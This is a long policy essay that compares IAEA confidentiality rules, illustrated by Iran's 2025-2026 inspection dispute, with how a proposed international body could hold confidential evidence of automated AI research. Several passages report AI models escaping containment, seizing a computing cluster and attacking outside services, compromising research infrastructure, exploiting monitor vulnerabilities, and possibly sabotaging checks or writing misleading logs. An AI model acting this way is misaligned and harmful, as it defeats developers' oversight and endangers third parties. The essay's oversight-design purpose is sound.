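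The Cairo arrangement was fragile from the start. Iran's Supreme National Security Council approved it but said it would lapse if anyone took further hostile action against Iran or its nuclear plants, according to The Caspian Post's *Iran Threatens to Terminate IAEA Deal If Hostile Actions Persist* (2025). Later that month, Iran also threatened to end cooperation if UN sanctions returned, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Iran to end cooperation with UN agency if sanctions reinstated*. The sanctions came back into force on 28 September.

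Iran still allowed some inspections that autumn. It refused most of the visits the Agency announced on 10 and 11 September, but later admitted inspectors to more of its Tehran laboratories. By 12 November, they had reached seven of the 13 declared facilities that the Agency believed were undamaged. Iran counted 11 inspections since late August, roughly a tenth of the 2024 rate.

On 20 November, the Board noted with concern that nobody had verified Iran's highly enriched uranium for more than five months. Before the attacks, the Agency had checked about 98 per cent of the uranium enriched up to 60 per cent, but by November it was relying on an old figure for the size of that stock.

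A new war began on 28 February 2026, and strikes again hit nuclear sites. Under the terms Iran's security council had set, this ended the Cairo arrangement, if it had not already ended. In June, Grossi said the Agency had never claimed that Iran was developing nuclear weapons and could not say so now, according to Armenpress' *IAEA has not claimed that Iran is developing nuclear weapons, Grossi says*. But without access, the Agency could not rule it out either, and that month it called the situation a "proliferation concern", according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *IAEA Raises 'Proliferation' Fears Over Iran Sites*.

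| Period | Where inspectors are known to have gone |
|---|---|
| 2024 | Plants across the country, in 493 inspections |
| 13 June to 26 August 2025 | Nowhere |
| 27 August to 12 November 2025 | Seven undamaged facilities, at Bushehr and in Tehran |
| Late February to early June 2026 | Bushehr |
| Quarter before the November 2026 Board meeting | Bushehr |

The last row comes from EconoTimes' *U.S. and European Powers Press Iran to Restore IAEA Site Access* (2026). For the question that worries the Board, Bushehr is the least informative site to inspect, because it is a power station and does not enrich uranium.

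In October 2026, Grossi told the Security Council that granting access was Iran's "legal obligation" (Al-Monitor, *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access*, 2026). In its report of 13 November, the Agency asked Iran for "incremental steps" towards inspections (Hürriyet Daily News, *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*). The Agency also wrote that it was "increasingly concerned" about the Isfahan enrichment plant, which it had never visited (Reuters, *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says*, 2026).

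On 19 November 2026, the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling". Iran had still not let inspectors into any of the plants bombed 17 months earlier, in June 2025, according to *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (Murphy, 2026).

### Leaks or attacks as the reason

Iran nearly always cites the attacks when it explains why inspectors cannot return. Its ambassador, Reza Najafi, told the Board in November 2025 that the American and Israeli strikes had caused the situation (Najafi (2025), in *Statement by H.E Reza Najafi before the Board of Governors*). In June 2026, another Iranian diplomat, Gharibabadi, wrote that the Agency had lost access and "continuity of knowledge" only after the two countries attacked plants under safeguards, according to Dawn. He complained that Grossi had never condemned the attacks.

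Iran gave the same reason that September, when it said normal inspections were "materially impracticable" during continuous aggression (Press TV's *Routine nuclear inspections ‘impossible’ amid aggression* (2026)). In November, it told the Agency that talks on monitoring could not proceed under military threat (Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026)). It also stated a "firm commitment" to resume full safeguards once legal and practical conditions allowed (Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring can't proceed* (2026)). Najafi then told the Board that holding Iran responsible for the disruption would reverse cause and effect (Press TV's *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats* (2026)).

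Iran's complaints about leaks mostly appear in separate statements, which attack Grossi's conduct or the Agency's impartiality. But EconoTimes reports one case from November 2026 in which Iran cited both its security concerns and an American reward offer for nuclear information. The offer gives Iran some reason to worry that people who visit its plants might sell what they see, but it does not show that the Agency has caused a leak.

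Iran's decisions about access fit this reading. It has been strictest about the bombed plants and the enriched uranium that they held, but it let inspectors into its Tehran laboratories in the autumn of 2025. If its main worry were that inspectors spy for Israel, it might have kept them out of the laboratories too. It could also have rejected individual inspectors, as it had done before. In June 2025, Iran told the Agency that it had withdrawn its acceptance of some inspectors from three European states after a Board resolution, and that 125 other inspectors remained in the office that handles Iran.

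Iran may also have unstated motives, such as hiding the condition of its uranium or holding back access to trade for sanctions relief. It had already reduced cooperation well before the war, in February 2021, when it stopped applying the additional protocol and the rule that requires early notice of new plants. Its public explanations are better evidence of what it wants other governments to accept as a good reason than of how it actually decides.

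The two grievances are connected. The Agency wants Iran to report where its highly enriched uranium is, and that report would also serve as a list of targets. States can keep sensitive design papers at home, but this arrangement does not cover accounting reports. Iran therefore has to trust the Agency's secrecy more than it did before June 2025, while its own officials are telling the public that the Agency works for Israel.

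### What an unproved charge can do

The accusations about leaks have probably damaged inspections much less than the bombs have, but they still have some effect, whether or not they are true. An Iranian official who wants to admit inspectors now has to explain why he would show the uranium to people whom the head of Iran's own nuclear organisation accuses of informing the enemy. The Agency's inspectors also have to consider whether Iran prepared its answers from a stolen list of questions, even if Iran never saw that list.

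Each side could do more to settle the matter. The Agency could show its evidence about the stolen documents, with the sources removed, to a few people whom Iran also trusts. Iran could ask for arbitration under its safeguards agreement and produce the Israeli copies of its letters. Neither seems to have tried. A full hearing would be risky for both, since the Agency might have to reveal how it discovered the theft and Iran might have to reveal how it got documents out of Israel. Without a hearing, Iran can repeat its charge before each Board meeting with almost no risk to itself, and the Agency can do little except deny it.

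## What evidence of automated AI research consists of and whom its disclosure would harm

In automated AI research, AI systems do the work instead of people, which can include choosing what to study, writing code, running experiments and interpreting the results. Developers increasingly delegate this work to agents, AI systems that carry out a task in many steps with limited supervision. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* calls the far end of this trend "recursive self-improvement", in which an AI system designs and develops its own successor without people. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, writes that it has not reached this point.

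Nuclear inspectors can count centrifuges and weigh uranium. But an AI developer whose agents did nearly all its research might look much the same from outside as one whose staff did it, with the same buildings and chips. Most of the evidence is in the developer's own records, which an evidence holder, a proposed international body, would receive and keep confidential.

### Why outsiders want the evidence early

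*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) describes two main worries. Automation could bring dangerous capabilities sooner, before anyone has built defences against them. It could also leave fewer people who understand the research well enough to notice when an agent has made a mistake or sabotaged an experiment.

Both problems could grow quickly if better agents help build still better ones, and governments usually take years to write rules. Some of the pressure for action comes from inside the industry. In July 2026, over 1,300 employees of AI companies signed a letter asking the US government to support an international effort to "pace" automated AI development, according to the Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for mandatory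 safety rules in September.

An evidence holder might receive six kinds of evidence:

| Evidence | What it reveals | What a rival could gain |
|---|---|---|
| Share of research tasks that agents finish unaided | Which work still needs people | Advice on what to give its own agents |
| Computing power that agents use | How much work agents attempt | Signs of the developer's budget and priorities |
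| Staff time saved | Whether researchers find the agents useful | Very little |
| Pace of algorithmic gains | Whether research is speeding up | A target to aim at, or the method itself if details leak |
| Test results for unreleased models | How far the developer is ahead of its public products | Warning of the next product |
| Incidents | Whether the developer can control its agents | Weaknesses to exploit |

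### The share of tasks that agents finish

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), a report dated 18 November, estimates that in October the company's agents finished 46 per cent of the delegated research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 per cent in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13 to 35 per cent, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) reports that agents succeeded at 79 per cent of checks on training runs but failed at 75 per cent of tasks that involved writing inference code, which runs a finished model for its users.

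Because of these differences, the average can rise even if the agents don't improve. If researchers gave agents equal numbers of monitoring and inference tasks, the agents would finish 52 per cent of them at OpenAI's rates. If the researchers instead gave them four monitoring tasks for every inference task, the rate would rise to 68 per cent. OpenAI's mix of tasks changed between March and October, so outsiders cannot tell how much of the increase came from better models.

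The figures also leave out everything that researchers chose not to delegate. A researcher who doubts that an agent can pick the next big experiment won't ask it to, so the agent's inability never counts as a failure. An earlier report with the same main title, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (6 September 2026), acknowledged that high-level planning was still a minimal part of what agents produced. Its success rates relied on an AI classifier's judgments and excluded tasks with an uncertain outcome. In the preceding six months, people had stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks.

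An agent that succeeds half the time may still need someone to check all its work, so Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, looked at the length of task that agents finish 80 per cent of the time. For OpenAI's agents, Naam's figures imply tasks that would take a person about 12 minutes, whereas an extrapolation from benchmark tests gave nearly 27 hours. Some delegated tasks may have been impossible for anyone, which would make the agents look worse than they are, but that could hardly explain the whole gap.

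Anthropic instead measures how much of its AI research and development is automated, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (2026), in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作*. The company sampled about 15,000 tasks from its work records, internal messages and other documents for July 2026. Claude studied how staff and AI carried them out, and a separate Claude model rated the degree of automation. By this measure, Claude "led" 26 per cent of Anthropic's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1 per cent in February, but did none of it fully autonomously. To lead a task, Claude has to do most of it from a broad instruction while a person supervises.

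Anthropic's index weights tasks by the human working time they take, so it allows a rough calculation. If the 26 per cent had taken people no time and nothing else had changed, the same staff could have done about 1.35 times as much work. The true effect could be larger, because Claude also helped with most of the remaining tasks, or smaller, because a shortage of computing power might have held everything up. The estimate is also open to doubt because Claude rated its own share of the work.

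Nobody can tell from OpenAI's 46 per cent and Anthropic's 26 per cent which company has automated more. The Agency avoids this problem by applying standard units, such as the "significant quantity", to every state. A rival could gain commercially by learning from OpenAI's figures that agents are worth using to watch training runs, but OpenAI was evidently willing to reveal this. That doesn't prove the next figures will be as harmless to publish, because companies can publish their good results and withhold the rest.

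### Computing power and staff time

In mid-August, the median OpenAI researcher used more than $600 of AI a day at the prices outside customers pay. By October the figure was $2,400. Across the research organisation, agents worked 3.1 eight-hour days in August for every day of human work. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that this measures how much work OpenAI gives its agents, not how many researchers they could replace. An agent can run all night and produce nothing useful, and researchers complained to OpenAI about "AI slop".

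Records of what the computing power was used for would reveal more. In July, OpenAI found that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, and it paused one type of training on its newest models for two weeks. On 7 August it imposed further restrictions on its Astra model. Over the next week, in the training that OpenAI analysed, the computing power devoted to Astra-class models fell by 59 per cent. But other models took up about 85 per cent of what Astra had lost, so the total barely changed. An outsider who knew only about the restrictions might have thought that OpenAI had slowed down.

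A competitor would want these records too. If a developer moved half its computing power from one training method to another, competitors could guess which method it considered more promising. Chan and colleagues suggest that governments set up confidential reporting for data such as the distribution of computing power, computing power's share of research spending, the use of AI in high-stakes decisions, and attempts by AI systems to subvert research. They add that the data could be reported as totals for the whole industry. Totals would not hide much, because there are so few leading developers. If three companies reported, each could subtract its own figure and learn the sum of the other two.

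Estimates of staff time saved are less sensitive and less informative. OpenAI asked 101 people how many colleagues they would give up for three months' access to its best agents, and the median answer was 40 per cent of the team. People may answer very differently when the trade is hypothetical. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, reviewed a staff survey that Anthropic had used in a risk report and concluded that the survey gave little evidence about the level of risk. The sample was small, and earlier research had found that people struggle to answer such questions accurately. Software that tracked researchers' time would give better data, but it could expose individual employees' working habits, and a leak would mainly harm those employees.

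### Algorithmic gains and unreleased models

Chan and colleagues propose measuring algorithmic progress by the computing power needed to reach a fixed test score. If a developer needs half as much as it did a year ago, its efficiency has doubled. This measure shows more directly than task counts whether the research is producing better AI. A competitor who learned only the rate of progress would know that an improvement exists, but not how to make it.

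METR examined evidence of this kind at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026. Its staff reviewed internal data on test scores, computing power, headcount and AI use, and held about 15 interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They estimated that Anthropic's scores on a combined benchmark had risen since October 2025 at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR guessed that AI caused perhaps 80 per cent of the acceleration.

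Unreleased models seem to matter a lot to this result. IFP notes that, as of August, independent testing by the research group Epoch AI showed no recent speed-up in general AI progress. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, argues that someone who looks only at public models could still see one jump followed by the old rate of progress, but that internal models rule this out. Anyone who waits for product releases may therefore notice an acceleration late. A competitor could use unreleased models' scores to learn early what it will soon have to beat.

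METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that "could accelerate other AI developers". The redactions covered estimates of algorithmic progress, important intermediate measurements, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts.

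Anthropic's reason could be commercial, since it competes with those developers, or it could be safety, since it has called for the whole industry to slow down. Outsiders can't tell which, much as inspectors at Resende couldn't tell what Brazil's panels were protecting. Naam calls the redactions irresponsible. Mowshowitz would have preferred fewer but accepts them as a condition of getting a report at all, and suggests that Congress subpoena the evidence.

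Redaction is easier to defend for methods than for conclusions. In its public risk report in August, Anthropic said that AI had significantly sped up its research but had not yet doubled its pace. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version put the central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but that the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risks from the models of mid-July were low, but says those models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. The difference between "not yet two" and "just below two, possibly more" would be of almost no use to a competitor, but a government deciding whether to act would want to know it.

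The outside check was also incomplete. Anthropic had planned to let METR examine how it divided its computing power between safety and making models more capable, but dropped this midway. *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* had given Anthropic's own figures on how it allocated computing power for one week in July.

### Incidents

In July 2026, unreleased OpenAI models broke out of the environment meant to contain them, took over one of the company's computing clusters and attacked outside services, including the AI platform Hugging Face. An incident like this is better evidence of how well a developer controls its models than a success rate is. The full technical report would also show an intruder, or another badly behaved model, how the models got out.

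Aggregate figures carry less of this risk, but they can be hard to interpret. In August, Anthropic's monitoring system blocked about 0.002 per cent of more than a billion agent decisions. That is more than 20,000 blocked actions, some of which may have been false alarms. A second system flags about 100,000 conversations a week for further checks, and only about 50 of those reach a human reviewer. Outsiders learn from these figures that people see very little of what the agents do, but someone hoping to misuse an agent might learn this too.

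Deliberate tests of a company's defences reveal weaknesses, which makes the results both useful and sensitive. Bot Mutiny reports that METR and another research organisation, Redwood Research, found vulnerabilities in the system that OpenAI used in July to monitor its internal agents. OpenAI says it has fixed those that affected the working system. Until a developer has fixed a vulnerability, publishing its details would help attackers more than voters. Publishing the number of vulnerabilities and how long each went unfixed would carry much less risk.

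### What developers have to disclose

IFP finds that US federal and state laws require developers to publish very little data on AI capabilities or the automation of research. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, require large developers to publish safety frameworks that also cover models used internally, but neither has requirements specific to automated research. IFP says that neither would have required OpenAI to disclose the July incident. Two bills in Congress would go further. The FRONTIER Act would require confidential summaries of the catastrophic risks from internal use, and reports of critical incidents within 72 hours. The AI Incident Reporting Act would cover internal models that show, unprompted, that they can materially accelerate or automate AI research.

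IFP wants companies to publish automation data voluntarily, and would limit new legal duties to risk management, incidents, whistleblower protection and the documents that set out how models should behave. OpenAI goes further, arguing that the law should require developers to publicly track their progress towards recursive self-improvement. More data would not settle what to do with it. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) points out that the companies reporting these metrics have not proposed levels at which the metrics would trigger limits, whereas IAEA inspectors know how much missing uranium is a problem.

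### Copying an idea and building a centrifuge

IFP argues that the commercial and geopolitical risks of disclosure are manageable, because the leading American and Chinese developers probably already know most of the general technical facts, apart from some recent breakthroughs. The argument seems right for task counts and spending totals, but those breakthroughs include the secrets that developers care about most.

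Suppose a developer discovers that training a model on its data in a different order halves the computing power needed. If its next training run would have cost $1 billion, the discovery saves $500 million. A competitor that read a one-sentence description of the discovery could test it on a small model within days and use it in its own next run. A government that steals a centrifuge drawing still needs special materials, a factory that can make the rotors, and uranium, and inspectors or customs officers may catch it trying to get them. The AI competitor already has the chips it needs, so there would be nothing to intercept.

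Some ideas are harder to copy because they work only with the developer's own data or software. Most ideas would benefit only companies with a lot of computing power, but those companies are the developer's main competitors. Researchers also take ideas with them when they change jobs, so a developer whose idea leaked would find it hard to prove that the evidence holder was to blame.

AI secrets probably go out of date faster than nuclear ones. A competitor may discover the same technique a few months later, whereas a centrifuge design can remain dangerous for decades. An evidence holder might therefore need to keep each secret for less time, but a leak in the first week could do most of the damage, and disciplining the employee responsible a year later would not undo it.

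The developer would lose commercially, and its government might lose part of a national lead. IFP expects research advances to become more valuable to foreign intelligence services as AI research is automated. As with weapons know-how, a leak could also harm the public, because a leaked method might speed up every developer and leave less time to prepare defences.

Disclosing even a single figure, such as the share of its research a developer has automated, could do harm. A government that learned that a foreign developer had automated nearly all its research might press its own companies to catch up and skip precautions. An employee of the organization holding the evidence could use that figure to trade shares in the developer or its chip suppliers. A success rate does not help an attacker choose missile targets, though, whereas a declaration of Iran's enriched uranium might.

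An evidence holder could avoid many of these harms by collecting numbers but not the developers' ideas. But the evidence METR found most informative included details of bottlenecks, because a forecast of further acceleration depends on what might stop it. If a developer explained that it was running out of practice problems hard enough to train its next model, the evidence holder would understand the forecast much better, but a competitor who saw the explanation would know what to work on.

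## Which of the IAEA's protections would work for AI evidence

An evidence holder could copy most of the IAEA's rules about who may see a secret. It would find it harder to copy the Agency's ways of revealing part of a secret, which rely on physical barriers and on having many states to report about. The main protections would fare roughly like this:

| IAEA protection | Would it work for AI evidence? | Main change needed |
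|---|---|---|
| Secrecy by default | Yes | Limit how people use the evidence, as well as who sees it |
| Staff duties | Partly | Restrict where staff work after they leave |
| Refusal of inspectors | Partly | Cap the number of refusals, and cover analysts too |
| Access based on need | Yes | Keep research methods from staff who compare companies |
| Examination on the premises | Yes | Make it possible to detect altered records |
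| Managed access | Only after a redesign | Let software read what inspectors should not |
| Summary reports | Mostly not | Publish much coarser figures |

### What the existing proposals cover

In September 2026, the leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission called for mandatory testing of the most advanced AI and for a possible international oversight body, according to *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026). By then, people had been discussing an "IAEA for AI" for years, but mostly in terms of how to verify whether a company or government is following a rule. They have paid less attention to how to keep what the verifier learns confidential.

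In *Do We Want an “IAEA for AI”?*, Wasil (2024) looked at how the IAEA dealt with Iran and how the OPCW dealt with Syria and Russia, and concluded that such bodies provide valuable verification but depend on national governments, especially the major powers, for enforcement. In *Iran and the opportunities and limits of an “IAEA for AI”*, Brundage thinks an AI agency would need access to data centres and a reputation for neutrality. Even then, it would struggle to establish "last mile" facts, such as whether a company has disabled a safety feature that was slowing down its automated research. Neither discusses how the agency would protect what it learned, though an agency that leaked would probably lose its access and its reputation.

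The most basic objection to the comparison is also about verification. Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, points out that nuclear inspectors can count centrifuges and measure isotopes, whereas AI capabilities have no physical equivalent. Tests can show that a model can do something but cannot prove that it can't. This matters for confidentiality too, because an inspector with nothing to count has to read the company's records, which contain its ideas.

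Krawec (2026), in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, looks for an AI equivalent of 24 of the Agency's tools. Confidentiality comes up mainly in one, a hardware inventory. Companies would list the chips, memory and networking equipment in each data centre and submit the list privately, as states do with their nuclear material. Krawec thinks keeping the lists confidential might make developers more willing to take part, but rates the idea's feasibility as low because no international body has the power to demand them. A list of chips is also much less sensitive than a research log.

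Several technical papers treat confidentiality as a central requirement. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) looks for ways to check compliance with rules on AI without exposing models, data or code to theft. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) discusses running tests on data that the tester cannot read. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) goes furthest towards legal rules. It contains a complete draft treaty that cites the secrecy clause in INFCIRC/153.

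These papers are mostly about how to enforce limits on large training runs or on chips. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares the verification and enforcement measures in eight proposed agreements, but leaves out proposals about institutional design, where most secrecy rules would be. Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, likewise argue that limits on frontier AI can be verified, reported and independently audited.

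An evidence holder would have a different task: measuring how much research AI does while the companies are still competing. Chan and colleagues come closest to addressing this task. They rate the sensitivity of each measure they propose, from low for staff surveys to high for the division of computing power and the use of AI in major decisions. They want companies to report both highly sensitive measures, among others, to governments in confidence.

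### The secrecy rule and the staff it binds

An evidence holder's confidentiality rule should be as broad as paragraph 5 of INFCIRC/153, which applies even if nobody can show that disclosure would do harm. A company often cannot tell which details a competitor would find useful, and by the time it had proved the harm, the competitor would already have the information.

The rule needs two changes. It should restrict use as well as disclosure, because a government official who learned what was holding back a foreign developer could steer their own country's researchers around the problem without publishing the information. It should also settle in advance what the holder will publish. If each company had a veto like the one states have under INFCIRC/153, the company with the most alarming figures could block publication. Even with these changes, the rule would not settle when the holder should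 warn governments or the public.

The duties the IAEA places on its staff would be harder to transfer. An evidence holder needs people who can tell when a research log is misleading, and most of them have worked for an AI developer or could easily get a job with one. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies have only about 5,000 technical staff. If the holder copied the Agency's seven-year limit on staff service, it would be training people who could then leave to work for the companies it examines.

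A former employee can use an idea without any disclosure that an investigator could detect. They might suggest the right experiment at their new company, and nobody could prove that they hadn't thought of it themselves. A paid waiting period of a year or so before former employees could join a developer would help, because many AI secrets lose their value quickly. It would also make the holder more expensive to run, and some good candidates would refuse the job even with the wait paid.

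The IAEA itself can only discipline staff who leak confidential information. Scher and colleagues write that staff face criminal penalties for leaks, but prosecution is difficult in practice. An AI treaty could do better by requiring every member to make such leaks a crime.

The holder's software raises a similar problem. The holder would probably need AI to review the logs, and the best models belong to the companies it is examining. Sending one company's records to a model on a competitor's servers would defeat the purpose of keeping them confidential. The holder could follow the Agency's example and run a model offline on its own computers, though it might have to accept a weaker one.

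Companies would want a right to refuse inspectors. Under Scher and colleagues' draft, the inspected country and the country that asked for a challenge inspection must both approve the team, and the treaty's technical body helps keep lists of approved inspectors. For AI companies, the main problem would be the small number of experts. If each of five companies could reject anyone who had ever worked for the other four, there might be hardly anyone left. Each company could instead refuse a fixed number of inspectors a year without giving a reason, and have to give a reason for any more. The right should also cover analysts at headquarters, whom states cannot refuse under the IAEA's rules.

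An evidence holder should find it easier than the Agency to limit staff to the information they need, because the Agency has to bring together everything it knows about a state. The staff who compare companies need only a few figures from each. A different small team could handle the methods and plans for each company, so that nobody except perhaps the head would know the secrets of two competitors.

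### Reading records at the company

On-premises examination may suit AI better than it suits nuclear plants. Most of the evidence is already on the company's computers, and an inspector who reads a log there and leaves with a single number puts very little at risk. Scher and colleagues use this method for large training runs. Inspectors may review the code and data on site, where the system logs their access, but may not take away data or storage devices.

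*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) also suggests placing full-time auditors inside AI companies. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has kept resident inspectors at every American nuclear power plant since 1978. A resident auditor would notice more than a visiting one but also learn many more secrets, so a company would have good reason to care where the auditor worked next.

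The method's weakness is that the company keeps the evidence and could rewrite it. The Agency relies on seals to protect paper drawings, but a digital fingerprint, or "hash", works better for computer files. A hash is a short code that a computer calculates from a file. If anyone changes a single character of the file, the code no longer matches, but nobody can reconstruct the file from the code unless the file is very short.

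A company could send the holder a fingerprint of its research logs every night. The holder would learn nothing about the research, but could check months later that the logs had not changed. This would commit the company to its records in advance, as mailbox declarations do for plant operators. A fingerprint cannot show that the logs were true when the company wrote them, but if the company later deleted one, the holder would know it was missing.

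Managed access is much harder to copy. At an enrichment plant, the pipes that inspectors need to see are separate from the rotors that the operator wants to hide. But in a research log, the entry showing that an agent chose an experiment without help also describes the experiment. If the company blacks out the descriptions, inspectors cannot tell whether the agent made an important decision or did something trivial, such as renaming files.

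Inspectors could instead ask a yes-or-no question, like the go/no-go radiation check in centrifuge halls. They might ask whether AI leads more than half of the company's research. A competitor would learn little from a "no", but inspectors would also miss a rise in AI's share from 10 to 49 per cent.

It would probably be better to let inspectors read what they need and to protect the information when it leaves the building. Anthropic did something like this when it showed METR evidence that it then removed from the public report. The holder should also copy the condition in Article 7 of the additional protocol that concealment must not prevent a credible conclusion. If a company hid too much, the holder would then report that it could not confirm the company's figures.

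### One quarterly declaration

Suppose five companies have agreed to declare every quarter the share of their research that AI led, using the same definition. One company calculates that AI led 40 per cent of its research. Its full declaration also explains which experiments the agents ran, how the company divided its computing power, and what is stopping it from automating more.

The full declaration stays at the company, where three inspectors read it in a room whose computers have no outside connection. The company has listed 50,000 research tasks it finished during the quarter, and the holder already has a fingerprint of the list. The inspectors choose 400 tasks at random, read the logs and decide that AI led 160 of them.

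If the tasks are of similar size, a sample of 400 has a margin of error of about five percentage points, so the result fits the declared 40 per cent. If the company had declared 25 per cent, the inspectors would have expected to find about 100 such tasks, and 160 would be far too many to explain by chance. The check depends on the list being complete, since a company could leave out its most automated project.

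The inspectors leave with one page that gives the declared share, the result of their check, the number and severity of any incidents, and a sentence about the main obstacle to further automation. The company may ask them to reword that sentence if it reveals a method, but it cannot change the figures.

At the holder's headquarters, the page has an access list with nine names:

- the three inspectors, two analysts assigned to the company, a reviewer and the head of the organisation may read the whole page;
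- two analysts who compare the five companies may see only the share and the result of the check.

The company receives the list, and the holder tells it 30 days before adding a name, as the OPCW does for states. The system records each time someone opens the page. If the sentence about the obstacle reached a competitor, an investigator would have seven people at the holder to question, far fewer than can read an IAEA Board paper. The leak might still have come from the company, where many more people would know about the obstacle.

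The holder can reveal a company's confidential figure by publishing a summary, even one that names no companies. Suppose it announces that AI led an average of 40 per cent of research at the five companies, and four of them have already published their own shares of 30, 35, 45 and 50 per cent. The five shares must add up to 200, and the four known ones add up to 160, so the fifth company's share must be 40 per cent.

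One company's secrecy therefore depends on what the other four choose to publish. Rounding the average helps, because subtracting the known shares multiplies the rounding error by the number of companies:

| Published average | Possible sum of the five shares | Fifth company's share |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly 40 | 200 | 40 |
| 40, to the nearest whole number | 197.5 to 202.5 | 37.5 to 42.5 |
| 40, to the nearest ten | 175 to 225 | 15 to 65 |

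Rounding to the nearest ten protects the fifth company well. But suppose its share jumps to 60 per cent in the next quarter while the others stay the same. The true average rises to 44, but the published average is still 40. Readers of the summary would miss the change they most needed to know about, although they would notice if all five companies' shares rose together.

The Agency has much less of this problem because its public statement covers large groups of states. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, expects regulators of frontier AI to concentrate on the 5 to 10 biggest companies. Even with ten companies, an average rounded to the nearest whole number would let anyone who knew nine of the shares work out the tenth to within five points either way.

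The holder could publish a conclusion instead of an average, such as "no company has passed the agreed limit". This reveals very little as long as no company has passed the limit. If one did, and four of the five had published figures below the limit, announcing the finding would identify the fifth. It would therefore be more honest to tell companies from the start that a serious finding will probably identify them.

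### Analysing records that the holder cannot read

Some of these problems would shrink if nobody at the holder had to read the logs. Scher and Thiergart describe one way to do this, a "trusted execution environment", which is a sealed area of a chip that runs only programs that both sides have approved. They discuss it as a way to test a country's AI models, but it could also rate research logs:

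1. The company and the holder examine the rating program together and approve it.
2. The company encrypts its logs and sends them to the sealed area.
3. The chip confirms that it is running the approved program, and decrypts the logs inside the sealed area.
4. The program rates every task, and only the final figure comes out.

The holder would get the 40 per cent figure without seeing any of the experiments, and the company could not alter the result. The program could also cover all 50,000 tasks instead of 400.

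In November 2024, Scher and Thiergart expected minimal versions of this technology to be available soon, but doubted that existing AI chips could resist a determined government. They wrote that the vast majority of the methods in their report needed years of development. In 2025, Baker and colleagues found that security features built into chips could eventually reveal the most about what the chips are doing, but that these features still had unsolved technical problems and severe security weaknesses.

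The holder could instead use separate devices that both sides have inspected. Baker and colleagues suggest taps on the cables between chips, and sensors that measure things like power use. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) outlines a gateway that would record the traffic of a whole computing cluster for later checks, though the design is still schematic. If no device is good enough, the two sides could guard a small data centre together and run the analysis there. Scher and Thiergart note that physical inspections can often stand in for technology that is not ready.

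A sealed analysis has limits that better chips would not remove. The program answers only the question it was given, whereas an inspector reading the same logs might notice that agents were hiding failed experiments. The answers can also reveal secrets if the holder can ask any question. If it asked what share of tasks concerned the order of training data, the answer would show competitors what to investigate. The two sides would therefore need to agree on a list of permitted questions.

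On the other hand, a sealed archive would make mistakes easier to correct than an old go/no-go reading does. If a company had to keep its encrypted logs and deposit digital fingerprints of them when they were made, the holder could run a new check on the old records whenever a new suspicion arose.

Scher proposes a related method in which an AI system reads all of a company's code, experiment logs and research documents, and reports only findings that matter for compliance. It is difficult to ensure that the review takes place every time it should. Someone might also trick the reviewing AI, or the AI might sabotage the check. Trickery seems to be a particular problem for automated research, because the agents under review write many of the logs and could put misleading text in them.

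### Companies' secrets and rival governments

Because governments sign the treaties, nuclear companies have to complain through a government. This would be a greater problem in AI, where companies own most of the secrets that an evidence holder would collect and have more to lose than most of their governments do.

Belfield proposes an International AI Agency that would monitor national regulators. Countries without a certified system of regulation could not import the most advanced chips. A body that held AI evidence could work the same way and leave the detailed records with the national regulator, so fewer foreigners would see them. But other governments would then have to trust a regulator whose country benefits from the lead of the company it regulates. Scher raises a similar worry about search warrants, and suggests they may have to be international to avoid "lax self-policing".

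The two approaches could work together. The regulator could keep the records and accompany the inspectors, while the international holder chose which records to check. Each company could also have a contract with the holder giving it the right to an investigation, a copy of the findings and compensation for a proven leak. A contract would not bind the governments that received the holder's reports, so the treaty would still have to bind them.

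Keeping information from member governments may be the hardest part of the problem. Scher and colleagues' draft allows inspectors to pass on only what is relevant to the treaty, and requires the technical body to protect commercial secrets. But the technical body must also give the United States and China, the two governments with the most to gain, all the information it receives or produces, and may not "filter or withhold" any of it.

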